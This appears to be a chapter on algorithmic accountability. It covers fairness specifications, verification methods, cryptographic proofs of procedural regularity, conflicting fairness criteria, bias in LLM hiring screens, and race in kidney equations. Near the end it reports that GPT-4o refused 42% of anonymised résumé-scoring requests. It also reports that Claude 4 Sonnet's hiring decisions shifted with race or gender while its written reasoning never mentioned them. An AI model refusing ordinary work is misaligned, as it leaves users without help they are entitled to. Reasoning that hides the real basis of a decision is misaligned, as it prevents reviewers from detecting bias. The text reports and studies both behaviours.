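Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that outsiders can examine the decision that a system was good enough to use, even if nobody can understand the model. This is a reply to the common objection that records are useless when a model is too complicated to understand. For example, an advertising company may be unable to explain why one person saw one advertisement, but it knows what click rate it wants and whether the system achieves it. Kroll thinks an organisation commits malpractice if it uses a system without establishing that the system suits the purpose, and that it should not be able to excuse itself by saying the technology is mysterious.

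Many organisations never write a full specification, but programmers usually write tests, and Kroll observes that these amount to a specification in practice. If the retailer's tests check only that average accuracy is above 75%, that is the standard its system had to meet. An auditor who finds no test that compares groups has evidence that the retailer did not require the system to perform similarly across them.

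Kroll wants the disclosure to cover the whole design process, including who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered, why they rejected them, and how they know the system meets the requirements they kept. At CarCorp, which sold car dealers the details of people seeking loans, such a record would have shown how "quality" came to mean only a credit score above 500. Current software development methods make this harder because teams revise the requirements and the program together, so there are fewer set points at which anyone else can review them.

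American law gives another reason to settle requirements early. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because minority candidates had passed at about half the rate of white candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city, but it did not object to designing an exam with fairness in mind before anyone takes it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) infers that building non-discrimination into software is legally safer for an organisation than correcting the results later.

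### Checking one requirement in four ways

Computer scientists try to express a specification as a set of invariants. An invariant is a fact about a program's behaviour that holds for every input. Suppose the retailer adopts this one: *changing only an applicant's gender never changes the decision*. Suppose also that its model, for applicants with less than four years' experience, is

score = 0.1 × years of experience + 0.5 if the applicant passed the typing test + 0.02 if the applicant is a man

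The retailer counts experience in whole months and interviews everyone who scores at least 0.6.

Anyone who reads this formula will notice the last term. Reading the code of a real system is less informative, because in machine learning the code usually describes the training method, not the resulting rule. Code review can show which inputs a program takes, including whether gender is one of them, but it often misses subtler faults. Heartbleed, a security flaw that endangered most internet users, went unnoticed for two years in public code.

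Testing means running the program on chosen inputs. Here there are 96 combinations of experience and typing result, and a tester can submit each one as a woman and as a man. The decision differs for only two of them, a typing pass with 10 months' experience and a typing pass with 11. With 11 months, a woman scores 0.592 and a man 0.612. A tester who picked 30 of the combinations at random would miss both faulty ones 47% of the time. Trying all 96 would reveal every difference, but adding 20 yes-or-no questions to the application form would raise the number of combinations to about 100 million. A single failure proves that the system violates the requirement, but however many tests succeed, an untried input could still fail. Testers who can see inside the program do better because they can concentrate on applicants close to the threshold.

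A mathematical proof covers every input. Gender changes the score by exactly 0.02, so it changes the decision only if a woman's score is at least 0.58 but below 0.6. A program called a solver can search for values of experience and typing result that produce a score in this range, and it will find the two combinations above. If the retailer had counted experience in whole years, every woman's score would be a multiple of 0.1. No score would fall in the range, so the solver would have proved that the requirement holds. But the model would still give every man an extra 0.02. The requirement is about decisions, so an auditor who objects to the bonus itself needs to state a different requirement.

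Monitoring checks decisions as the system makes them. Kroll, Huey and colleagues suggest having the program recalculate each decision with the person's gender reversed and confirm that the result is the same. This covers every real applicant, including unusual ones whom no tester would think of, and doesn't require understanding the model. However, it can't guarantee anything about future applicants. It also relies on an accurate log, and someone with access to the log file can rewrite it.

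### Proofs about neural networks

Proofs are harder for neural networks. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Once we know which units give zero, the network reduces to a linear formula like the retailer's, which a solver can handle. But with 50 units, there are more than a thousand trillion combinations of which units give zero, too many for a tool to check one by one in a reasonable time.

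*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents PyFair, a tool that joins two copies of a network so that they receive the same inputs except for the protected attribute, such as gender. It then searches for a case in which the copies disagree. "Concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic". The tool runs an actual example, records the conditions that determined its path through the network, and uses a solver to find an example that would take a different path. This lets it explore the network's behaviour systematically instead of guessing inputs.

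Other tools take a range of inputs, such as everyone with 6 to 12 months' experience, and approximate, layer by layer, the range of scores that could result. If all the scores in that range are on the same side of the threshold for both men and women, the requirement holds for all those inputs. If they are not, the result may be inconclusive, because the calculated range is usually wider than the real one.

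*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) distinguishes local fairness, which often covers only inputs close to particular people, from global fairness, which covers every possible input. A buyer should therefore ask which kind a vendor has verified. The paper also notes that verification doesn't improve an unfair model, and proposes a way to train networks so that the finished model comes with a guarantee.

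No tool can tell, for every hiring program, whether gender ever changes its decisions. If such a tool existed, we could use it to find out whether any other program, P, ever finishes. We would write a hiring program that runs P to the end and then interviews only men, and check it with the tool. Gender would change this program's decisions if P finishes, but not if P runs for ever, because then the hiring program never makes a decision. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it finishes, so the tool cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

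The theorem rules out a universal method but does not prevent anyone from checking a particular program. An ordinary trained network always finishes running, so the main obstacle to checking it is the time the check takes. Kroll, Huey and colleagues conclude that developers should design a program from the start so that its important properties are easy to prove.

### What the gender swap misses

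The retailer can satisfy its requirement by removing gender from the inputs. Code review, testing, proof and monitoring will then confirm that changing an applicant's gender never changes the decision. But the model can still use a proxy for gender. Kroll, Huey and colleagues give the example of job tenure, which is shorter on average for women because some leave to have children.

The hospital software did not use race as an input, so it would have passed a test that changed only each patient's race. The measure of unjustified disparity that Jung and colleagues propose could still detect the bias. A stricter test would also change everything else that would have been different if, for example, a female applicant had been a man, but an application form does not show what those differences would be.

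A model that corrects for bias can also fail the requirement. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a university that uses teachers' letters to predict applicants' grades. If teachers write weaker letters for one racial group, only a model that knows applicants' race can learn that members of this group do better than their letters suggest. It would then raise their predicted grades. Because of this correction, changing an applicant's race would change the prediction, and perhaps the decision, so the model could fail a race-swap test.

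### Showing that one rule applied to everyone

People rejected by a system may have the more basic worry that the organisation did not follow its own rule. Publishing the rule would not prove that the organisation used it in a particular case. Publication can also do harm, for example by showing tax evaders what triggers an investigation, and lenders cannot publish their customers' finances. Kroll, Huey and colleagues want people to be able to check that an organisation fixed its rule in advance and applied it to everyone, even when the rule stays secret. They call this procedural regularity and propose two cryptographic tools to achieve it.

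A commitment works like a digital sealed envelope. The organisation puts a file through a mathematical function, which produces a short string of characters (the commitment) and a key. The string reveals nothing about the file, so the organisation can publish it. If it later releases the file and the key, anyone can check that they match the string. It is practically impossible to find a different file and key that match, so the organisation cannot later substitute another file.

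A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, someone tries to convince a colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball are different colours. The friend hides the balls, swaps them or leaves them in place, and then asks whether they were swapped. Someone who sees the colours can always tell, but someone bluffing would have about a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row. The friend ends up convinced without learning which ball is red. Software can prove statements about calculations in a similar way.

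A lender could combine the two tools as follows:

1. Before anyone applies, it publishes commitment A, which seals its decision rule.
2. For each applicant, it publishes commitment B, which seals the applicant's data, and commitment C, which seals the decision.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the data in B, gives the decision in C.
4. Applicants and regulators check the proofs, and check that A is the same in every case.
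5. If there is a lawsuit, a court can order the lender to open the commitments, and can confirm that the contents match.

Commitments alone are not enough, because a dishonest lender could seal a meaningless file and refuse to open it. The proof in step 3 exposes this immediately. The lender can also prove facts about the secret rule. For example, if its program recalculates every decision with the applicant's gender reversed, the proof can show that no decision changed.

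Kroll, Huey and colleagues apply the method to the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which at the time offered 50,000 permanent-resident visas a year to people from under-represented countries. Software randomly ordered the applicants from each of six regions, and those at the top could get a visa if they were eligible. Some applicants suspected the government of choosing people it favoured, and programming errors made the first results of the 2012 lottery wrong. Publishing the code would not have settled the doubts, because the program drew new random numbers each time it ran. Nobody could reproduce a result, and an official could have rerun the program until it selected the people they wanted.

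In the proposed redesign, the program calculates all its random numbers from one starting number, called a seed. Outsiders help choose the seed. For example, each applicant could enter a number on the form. The State Department commits to the program and the applications, then proves that they produce the announced winners. The department could still add fictitious applicants and give their places to anyone it liked. Preventing that requires further methods, which researchers have developed for electronic voting.

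These techniques guarantee that a rule was applied consistently, but not that the rule was sensible. Robodebt's operators could have sealed its income-averaging formula in commitment A, applied it to everyone, passed every check and still created false debts.

Proofs about large models also take a lot of computing, especially if the owner has to prove each prediction separately. *FairZK* (2025) avoids this by calculating a measure of fairness from the model's parameters (its internal numbers) and summary information about the inputs, without running the model on a dataset. The owner can then prove the result while keeping the model secret. FairZK took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 47 million parameters, which was larger than any model earlier systems of this kind had handled. That is large enough for many scoring models, but large language models have billions of parameters.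 The result also depends on whether the summary information describes the people the model will score.

### How disclosure changes what a regulator should allow

Disclosure can also affect which inputs a regulator should permit. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) model a regulator that oversees many employers. Some employers are prejudiced, meaning they put less value on good work by members of a disadvantaged group. The regulator does not know which employers are prejudiced or which facts about applicants predict good work at each employer. Its only power is to ban employers from using certain facts.

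Suppose a prejudiced employer values good work from group B half as much as the same work from group A, and the regulator has banned the employer from using group membership. Applicants who pass a typing test have an 80% chance of doing the job well, and those who fail have a 50% chance. Commute length does not affect performance, but 90% of applicants with a short commute belong to group A and 90% of those with a long one belong to group B. Half of the applicants who pass the test have a short commute, as do half of those who fail.

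An applicant with a short commute is then worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 of the full value to this employer, and one with a long commute 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Multiplying by the chance of good work gives these scores:

| Applicant | Unprejudiced employer | Prejudiced employer |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test, short commute | 80 | 76 |
| Passed the test, long commute | 80 | 44 |
| Failed the test, short commute | 50 | 47.5 |
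| Failed the test, long commute | 50 | 27.5 |

The prejudiced employer prefers people who failed the test but live nearby to people who passed but live far away. This employer uses commuting distance to avoid group B, even though distance doesn't predict performance.

The regulator could ban the use of commute length. But at another firm, where shifts start at five in the morning, a long commute may predict poor attendance, and the ban would make that firm's choices less accurate. Rambachan and colleagues call this the flexibility tradeoff. A regulator that has to set one rule for all employers cannot avoid it, and in their model some discrimination always remains if prejudice is strong enough to change how employers rank applicants.

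Full disclosure removes the tradeoff. If every employer has to reveal its data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can see which facts predict good work at each firm. It should let each firm use those facts and ban all others, and it should ban group membership in every case. The firm with the early shifts may use the commute. The prejudiced employer may use only the typing test, so it has to rank applicants exactly as an unprejudiced employer would, and discrimination falls to zero.

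Disclosing only the decision rule achieves nothing in this model. The regulator would learn that an employer counts the commute against applicants, but not whether the commute predicts anything. An auditor who receives a finished model without the training data has much the same problem.

The result depends on three strong assumptions. The first is that the regulator wants only what unprejudiced employers would do anyway. The second is that group membership adds no information once the relevant facts are known, so banning its use does not make predictions less accurate. That would be untrue for the teachers' letters. The third is that disclosure reveals the exact relationship between each fact and performance, as if the data were unlimited, so there is never a choice between equally accurate models.

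The analysis of regulation also does not cover cases where the recorded outcome differs from the outcome that matters. A regulator that checked only whether each input predicted the target could have approved the hospital software's inputs, because they predicted costs.

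## What can a specification not settle?

Such a regulator would have verified the software without validating it. Verification shows that a system meets its specification, and validation shows that the specification suits the purpose and the people affected. The hospital software predicted costs well, so it would have passed verification, but it would have failed validation because the hospital wanted to find sick patients.

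Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, notes that "correct" can mean that a system follows its rules or that those rules are the right ones. How hard it is to show that the rules are right depends on how much one examines. With a credit score, one can ask whether the score reflects each borrower's risk of default. One can also ask whether it still works once loan officers rely on it and applicants try to game it, or whether lending as a whole discriminates against groups already at a disadvantage. A data scientist can answer the first question from repayment records, but the last depends partly on what distribution of credit is morally acceptable, which those records don't show.

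Careful engineers can also miss a bad requirement. In 1996 an Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself shortly after launch, at a direct cost of about $370 million. Its designers had left a program that the rocket needed only on the ground running after lift-off, and the program crashed on a number too large for its format. The official inquiry concluded that nobody had fully analysed the decision to leave it running.

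### Laws that are vague on purpose

The people who would have to agree on a better specification may be unable to. When presenting the cryptographic methods that Kroll and colleagues proposed, Kroll conceded that laws are often ambiguous because a precise version would be politically and practically infeasible. Legislators who disagree about many particular cases can still vote together for a ban on "unfair" treatment and leave the cases to the courts. "Fair use" in copyright law and "informed" consent in data-protection law are similarly open-ended.

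A program can't leave the question open in the same way. Suppose the law forbids the retailer from putting group B at an "unjustified" disadvantage. A judge can hear why the retailer's impact ratio is 0.70 and decide whether the reason is good enough. But the program needs a threshold before it can process the next applicant. Either someone at the retailer decides what "unjustified" means, or nobody does and the learning procedure produces some disparity by default. Kroll objects that leaving it to the learning procedure skips the bargaining and refinement that make a rule legitimate.

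Kroll proposes collecting evidence so that decisions can be reviewed after they are made. People who cannot agree on a definition of fairness may still agree on who should judge disputed cases and what records that person should see. The reviewer can use cryptographic proofs to check that the records are genuine and that the organisation applied one rule throughout. The reviewer also knows what happened, which the rule's writers have to guess.

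This works only if someone actually reviews the decisions. Kroll acknowledges that real oversight happens rarely, if at all, and that records achieve little when nobody acts on them. Review also comes after the damage. Robodebt ran for about four years before a court ruled it unlawful. An error in a program can harm more people than an error by an official in one office, because the program repeats it in every similar case until someone stops it.

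### Why fairness criteria conflict

The retailer's system had the same error rates in both groups, but its precision was 80% in group A and 57% in group B. While the groups' base rates differ, arithmetic makes it impossible in practice for any system to equalise both error rates and precision. This obstacle would remain even if people agreed on everything else.

A tool that warns judges about defendants who are likely to reoffend illustrates why. Here p is the base rate, PPV is precision (positive predictive value), and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

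1. A share p of the group will reoffend, and the tool catches 1 − FNR of them. Correct warnings therefore go to p × (1 − FNR) of the group.
2. For each correct warning there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying this by the first result gives the share of the group that receives a wrong warning.
3. The false positive rate is that share divided by the share of the group that will not reoffend, 1 − p.

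The result is an identity that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, the last two factors are equal and the first is not, so the false positive rates must differ. Suppose that precision is 0.7 and the false negative rate 0.3 in both groups, with 1,000 defendants in each:

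| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct warnings | 350 | 210 |
| Wrong warnings | 150 | 90 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| **False positive rate** | 30% | 13% |

A defendant who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a warning in group A as in group B. The designers could lower group A's false positive rate to 13% and keep its precision at 0.7, but its false negative rate would then rise from 30% to 70%. The tool would miss 350 of the 500 people in group A who will reoffend, instead of 150. The conflict disappears if the two groups have equal base rates. It would also disappear if the tool never gave a wrong warning, but nobody can predict crime that well.

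The best-known example is COMPAS, a tool built by the company Northpointe that courts across the United States use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, led by Julia Angwin, reported that its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants than for white ones. Its defenders replied that a high-risk score meant the same thing for both groups, since similar shares of those who received one were later rearrested. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) explains that the disparity ProPublica found was unavoidable once the tool prioritized criteria like the defenders'. So COMPAS could meet one reasonable specification only by violating another, and verification cannot determine which to adopt.

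The choice between equal precision and equal false positive rates depends on who should bear the burden of mistakes. Equal precision lets a judge read a warning the same way whichever group the defendant belongs to. If false positive rates are equal, people who would not reoffend face the same risk of a wrong warning in every group. The base rates are also disputable, because they come from arrests. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, as Mayson says they do for marijuana, then some of the difference in base rates is measurement error, and better records would reduce the conflict between the two criteria.

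Defenders of written specifications can reply that writing the choice down exposes it, but this holds only where the developer states the criterion. The identity holds for any yes-or-no judgement, so a judge who detains people by intuition makes the same trade-off without anyone seeing it. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues accept that formalising decisions makes discrimination more apparent, and say that the COMPAS investigation gave people a new way to understand racism in criminal justice. But they also object that software applies a single definition of fairness everywhere as if the argument were over, while people who decide case by case can keep arguing about it. They add that developers who call their tools fair rarely say what they mean by it. In the case of COMPAS, ProPublica had to work out the error rates from the outside.

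### The case against predicting what individuals will do

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that a better specification would not be enough for "predictive optimization", their term for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person based on that prediction. The retailer's model and the hospital software fit this definition. Robodebt does not, because it involved no machine learning, and PredPol does not, because it made forecasts about places.

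From 387 articles, reports and web pages, they collected 47 likely examples and chose eight with serious consequences, including COMPAS, a hiring product and a tool that predicts child maltreatment. They raise seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra tutoring won't help if the student is moving to another city.
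- The target may differ from what the organisation cares about, as cost differed from illness.
- The people whom the system scores may differ from those in its training data. One American pre-trial tool used 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those data, so its thresholds led to too many detentions.
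- Social outcomes are hard to predict. COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and a formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS did with 137.
- Error rates differ between groups, for the reason that Chouldechova's identity gives.
- A proper appeals process is expensive, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive.
- People change their behaviour to get better scores, for example by filling a résumé with words from the job advertisement.

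Their minimum standard is that a system should deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise. They found some evidence for every objection in all eight systems. They conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before using it, instead of critics having to prove harm each time.

The evidence is uneven. Earlier research had demonstrated the problem in the system itself for 22 of the 56 combinations of system and objection. For the other 34, the evidence came from similar systems or from the paper's own analysis. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues partly blame the companies' secrecy, which is plausible, but their case is still much stronger against COMPAS than against the life-insurance product on their list. Some of the objections also apply more to a particular specification than to prediction itself. For example, changing the target removed most of the hospital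 software's bias, although it did nothing about appeals or gaming.

A more serious reply is that without the software, someone still has to decide. A judge who sets bail is also predicting, often with a vaguer target than COMPAS's, and the same identity applies to the judge's errors. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. If untrained people do as well as COMPAS, the tool adds little, but it isn't necessarily worse than a judge.

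Hiring offers a rough comparison between people and machines. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, gave invented candidates to 29 language models and compared the results with earlier experiments in which researchers had sent applications to real employers. General-purpose language models are not trained to predict one employer's outcomes, so they fall outside the definition of predictive optimization, but they are a realistic alternative to a recruiter. The table shows how the favourable response rate changed for otherwise equal candidates, using the 20 models that developers had trained to follow instructions:

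| Candidate | Human employers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Black instead of white | −32% | +9% |
| Disabled instead of not disabled | −41% | −6% |
| Female instead of male | +4% | +13% |

The models were closer to equal treatment on race and disability and further from it on gender. The comparison is imperfect, because the models read profiles that stated these characteristics outright. Wang, Shen and Thaler also point out that a minority of employers account for most human discrimination, so regulators can in principle deal with them firm by firm, whereas the models' tendencies recur across developers and could spread to much of the labour market at once.

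Wang, Kapoor and colleagues also suggest alternatives to both human decision-makers and predictive software, such as simple eligibility categories or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. The retailer could draw its interviewees at random from those who pass the typing test. If its model is only slightly better than chance at predicting who will stay, the retailer would lose little by using a lottery, and everyone who passed would have the same chance of an interview. A developer who has to justify a system should therefore compare it with the best available alternative, which may be a lottery or a set of simple eligibility categories.

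### Instructions in place of a trained model

The retailer no longer has to train a model. It can give each résumé to a language model along with a paragraph that describes the job and forbids discrimination. That paragraph becomes much of the specification. It can again use vague words such as "unfair", because a language model can interpret them in some way. But the model processes the instruction as text along with the résumé, so the instruction may not take effect, as a threshold in ordinary code always does. The retailer has to measure whether it changes the decisions.

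Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction could remove racial and gender bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this held when the task looked more like real hiring. They gave models résumés that differed only in the race or gender suggested by the name, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

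In the simple version of the task, the warnings kept bias close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added a real company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same warnings, the gap in interview rates for one open model, Mistral Small, rose from 2% to 11%. Three leading commercial models showed racial gaps of 6–9% when they answered only yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed the gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the gaps back. The largest gaps were about 12%, and wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the careers page's language about diversity was responsible, but the bias remained when they deleted that language.

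They had more success by editing the model's internal activity:

1. They ran the model on short texts that signalled different races or genders and averaged its internal numbers for each group.
2. The difference between two groups' averages gave a direction in those numbers that tracks race or gender.
3. While the model screened résumés, they moved its internal numbers along that direction to the midpoint between the groups.

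The method usually reduced the gap to under 1% and always to under 2.5%. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group, which removing names would not have hidden. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. But the method requires access to the model's internals, so a retailer that rents a commercial model over the internet cannot use it.

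Instructions can fail in simpler settings too. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 Japanese-style résumés from 1 to 10 under male and female names. The female versions scored 0.16 points higher on average. An instruction to disregard the name and gender completely lowered that advantage by about 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. Removing the name nearly eliminated the advantage, as expected, since it made the male and female versions identical. But GPT-4o refused 42% of requests where a placeholder replaced the name. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording of the instruction, so another might work better. *RupeeBias* (2026), which tested financial guidance for people in India, found that a fairness instruction usually reduced bias but increased it in one model, GLM 5.1.

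The same specification can produce different behaviour in different models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models the same prompt, which did not mention discrimination, and 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose candidates with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. In a large field experiment with American employers, the gap was 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. An employer who upgraded the model but kept the prompt could therefore have reversed the direction of the bias.

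Wang, Shen and Thaler traced some of this to how developers train the models. They compared ten models before and after the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and respect human norms. During this stage, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the penalty for disabled candidates more than doubled. The models had barely responded to qualifications before it, so they may have seemed fair partly because they were hardly judging candidates at all. In the one family of models whose training data are fully public, the safety examples supported equal standing for disabled people less often than for women or racial minorities. A developer's attempt to teach general fairness can therefore help some groups more than others.

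Newer models may be less biased. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. But their prompts were minimal, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias under simple conditions. The result is encouraging about the models' default behaviour, but an employer can't use it to predict what will happen when the prompt includes a company description and a demand for only the best candidates.

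### Judgement where instructions run out

Language-model developers also write specifications, which apply beneath the retailer's instructions. OpenAI described its Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use their own judgement when no instruction covers the case, but must still serve what people intend and accept human oversight.

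OpenAI's Model Spec still contains rules. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. A chain of command determines which instruction applies when two conflict. But the revision drops much of the detailed guidance on style and adds a section on how a model should use past conversations and other context to work out what people want.

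There is a good case for this approach. No list of rules can anticipate every request, and a rule that nobody may depart from can produce results that the people who wrote it would reject, as Ofqual's did for strong pupils at weak schools. But compliance becomes harder to verify. There is a definite answer to whether a decision changes when the applicant's gender does, but two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a shortlist shows enough "care". Examples can narrow the disagreement if they deal with hard cases. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), thinks that many of OpenAI's new examples are not hard, because several considerations already point to the same answer. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the revised document, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters.

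A specification that relies on judgement needs the kind of review that Kroll recommends for vague laws, and the natural record to review would be the model's written reasoning. In one test by Karvonen and Marks, changing the race or gender that a résumé suggested reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) later found smaller hiring biases, of 3–5%, that other models also left out of their reasoning. A reviewer could not have detected these biases from the reasoning alone. They would have to run the same résumé again under a different name, which requires access to the model and the employer's exact prompt.

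## How can simple assumptions in a research prototype cause harm?

In early tests, a simple warning removed hiring bias from language models. These tests were research prototypes, meaning models, equations or experiments that someone builds to learn something. Their results were accurate for the simple task they used but did not always hold for more realistic hiring.

Researchers have a reasonable defence against blame when someone else relies on such a result and causes harm. A prototype does not itself reject applicants or send anyone to prison. Science also makes progress by simplifying. Ensign and colleagues could prove their result about police patrols because they used a simple imaginary precinct; a model with every street in Oakland would have been too complicated for a proof. Researchers also seldom know who will use their work, while the organisation that uses it knows its own purpose,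 the people affected and the consequences of mistakes. On this view, whoever puts a prototype to use must check that it suits the purpose.

The defence depends on users being able to see the simplification and correct for it. American medicine took more than 20 years to do so with an equation for kidney function.

### Race in kidney equations

Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is roughly the volume of blood plasma they filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring GFR directly is slow, expensive and invasive, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The more creatinine there is, the lower the estimate. But creatinine comes mainly from muscle, so a muscular person can have more of it than a thin person whose kidneys work equally well.

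Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, trace how race entered the calculation. An American study of diet and blood pressure had measured GFR directly in 1,628 patients with kidney disease. In 1999 its researchers used these measurements to fit an equation that estimates GFR from an ordinary blood test. They found that Black patients had more creatinine than white patients of the same age and sex with the same measured GFR, so the equation multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.21. To explain the difference, they cited older studies reporting that Black people have more muscle on average, but those studies had flaws such as convenience samples. Study staff had assigned race by skin colour, and the researchers counted 127 Hispanic, Asian and other patients as white.

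Many doctors saw the equation as an advance for equity. The previous standard came from 249 men in Canadian hospitals, whose race the researchers did not describe. The new equation had included women and Black patients, and it proved more accurate than the old one in a later study of Black Americans. In 2009 researchers replaced it with an equation based on 9,254 people from ten studies, with a smaller multiplier:

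estimate for a Black patient = 1.159 × estimate for anyone else of the same age, sex and creatinine level

National clinical guidelines recommended race-based equations, according to Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention*.

The multiplier was meant to correct a flawed proxy. Such a correction can make a model fairer, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' example of the teachers' letters, but this one depended heavily on who took part in the research. A single study supplied 1,807 Black participants. It included no one with diabetes, a leading cause of kidney disease, and nearly half of its participants had incomes below $15,000 a year. Doctors then applied the multiplier to anyone recorded as Black. Researchers who tested the equations in South Africa and Ghana found large errors. In two groups of people with African ancestry living in Europe, the multiplier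 made kidneys look substantially healthier than they were.

A modest error matters more when a decision has a cutoff. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that patients in the United States can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their GFR falls to 20. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient of the same age and sex have the same creatinine level, and the equation without the multiplier gives 18 for both. The white patient can start to build up waiting time. The multiplier raises the Black patient's estimate to 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, so that patient cannot start until the estimate without the multiplier falls to 20 / 1.159 = 17.3.

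Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, tested the 2009 equation on Black patients with kidney disease. For 311 of them, they could compare the estimates with direct measurements between 15 and 45:

| Measured GFR | Average error with the multiplier | Average error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 25 | +5.1 | +1.3 |
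| 40 to 45 | −0.1 | −5.9 |
| Whole range, 15 to 45 | +3.1 | −1.7 |

Neither version is accurate across the whole range. With the multiplier, the equation's estimates were almost exactly right on average for patients between 40 and 45, but much too high for those just above the transplant cutoff. Equations fitted this way tend to overestimate low values and underestimate high ones, so a small average error in a research sample is weak evidence of a small error at a particular cutoff. The equation's developers wanted a good estimate across a wide range, but transplant decisions required accuracy around 20.

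Zelnick and colleagues also followed 1,616 patients whose estimates started at 20 or above. During the study, 462 of them fell below 20 with the multiplier, and 589 would have without it. The median time to reach that point was 13.9 years with the multiplier and 12.0 years without.

Some evidence suggests that the multiplier also affected when patients joined the waiting list. Healio's *Black patients coded non-Black in GFR estimation wait-listed earlier for kidney transplant* (2021) describes a study of past records in which Black patients whom the calculation had treated as non-Black joined the list earlier, although their kidneys did not fail sooner.

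The effect on diagnosis was much wider. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimates that removing the multiplier would classify 981,038 more Black adults as having chronic kidney disease, raising the share from 5.8% to 10.4%. Some of those diagnoses could be wrong, because the equation without the multiplier underestimated kidney function in the healthier patients in Zelnick and colleagues' sample.

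### Repairing the waiting list

In 2021 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation that uses creatinine, age and sex but not race, as HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplant waiting lists, barred race-based estimates on 27 July 2022, but this did not restore waiting time that patients had already lost. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) explains that hospitals had a year from 5 January 2023 to check their waiting lists for Black patients who would have qualified earlier without the multiplier, and to ask OPTN to give them credit for that time.

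By June 2025, 21,119 patients had received a median of 1.7 years each, according to HealthDay (2026). The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, while the rate for everyone else did not change significantly. The policy is the most likely explanation because the rate for other patients did not rise similarly, although a before-and-after comparison cannot exclude every other cause. Rates in both groups then declined slowly.

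The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of the patients who received credit got a kidney during the study. But fewer than a third of Black candidates received any credit. Rohan Khazanchi, who led the study, suggested two reasons. Some people learn that they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail, so they have no earlier test results. And some hospitals had fewer resources to search for old results, which might be in another health system in another part of the country. OPTN could remove the multiplier from future calculations with a single rule, but correcting past decisions required records that hospitals could not always find.

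### A lending rule that lowers credit scores

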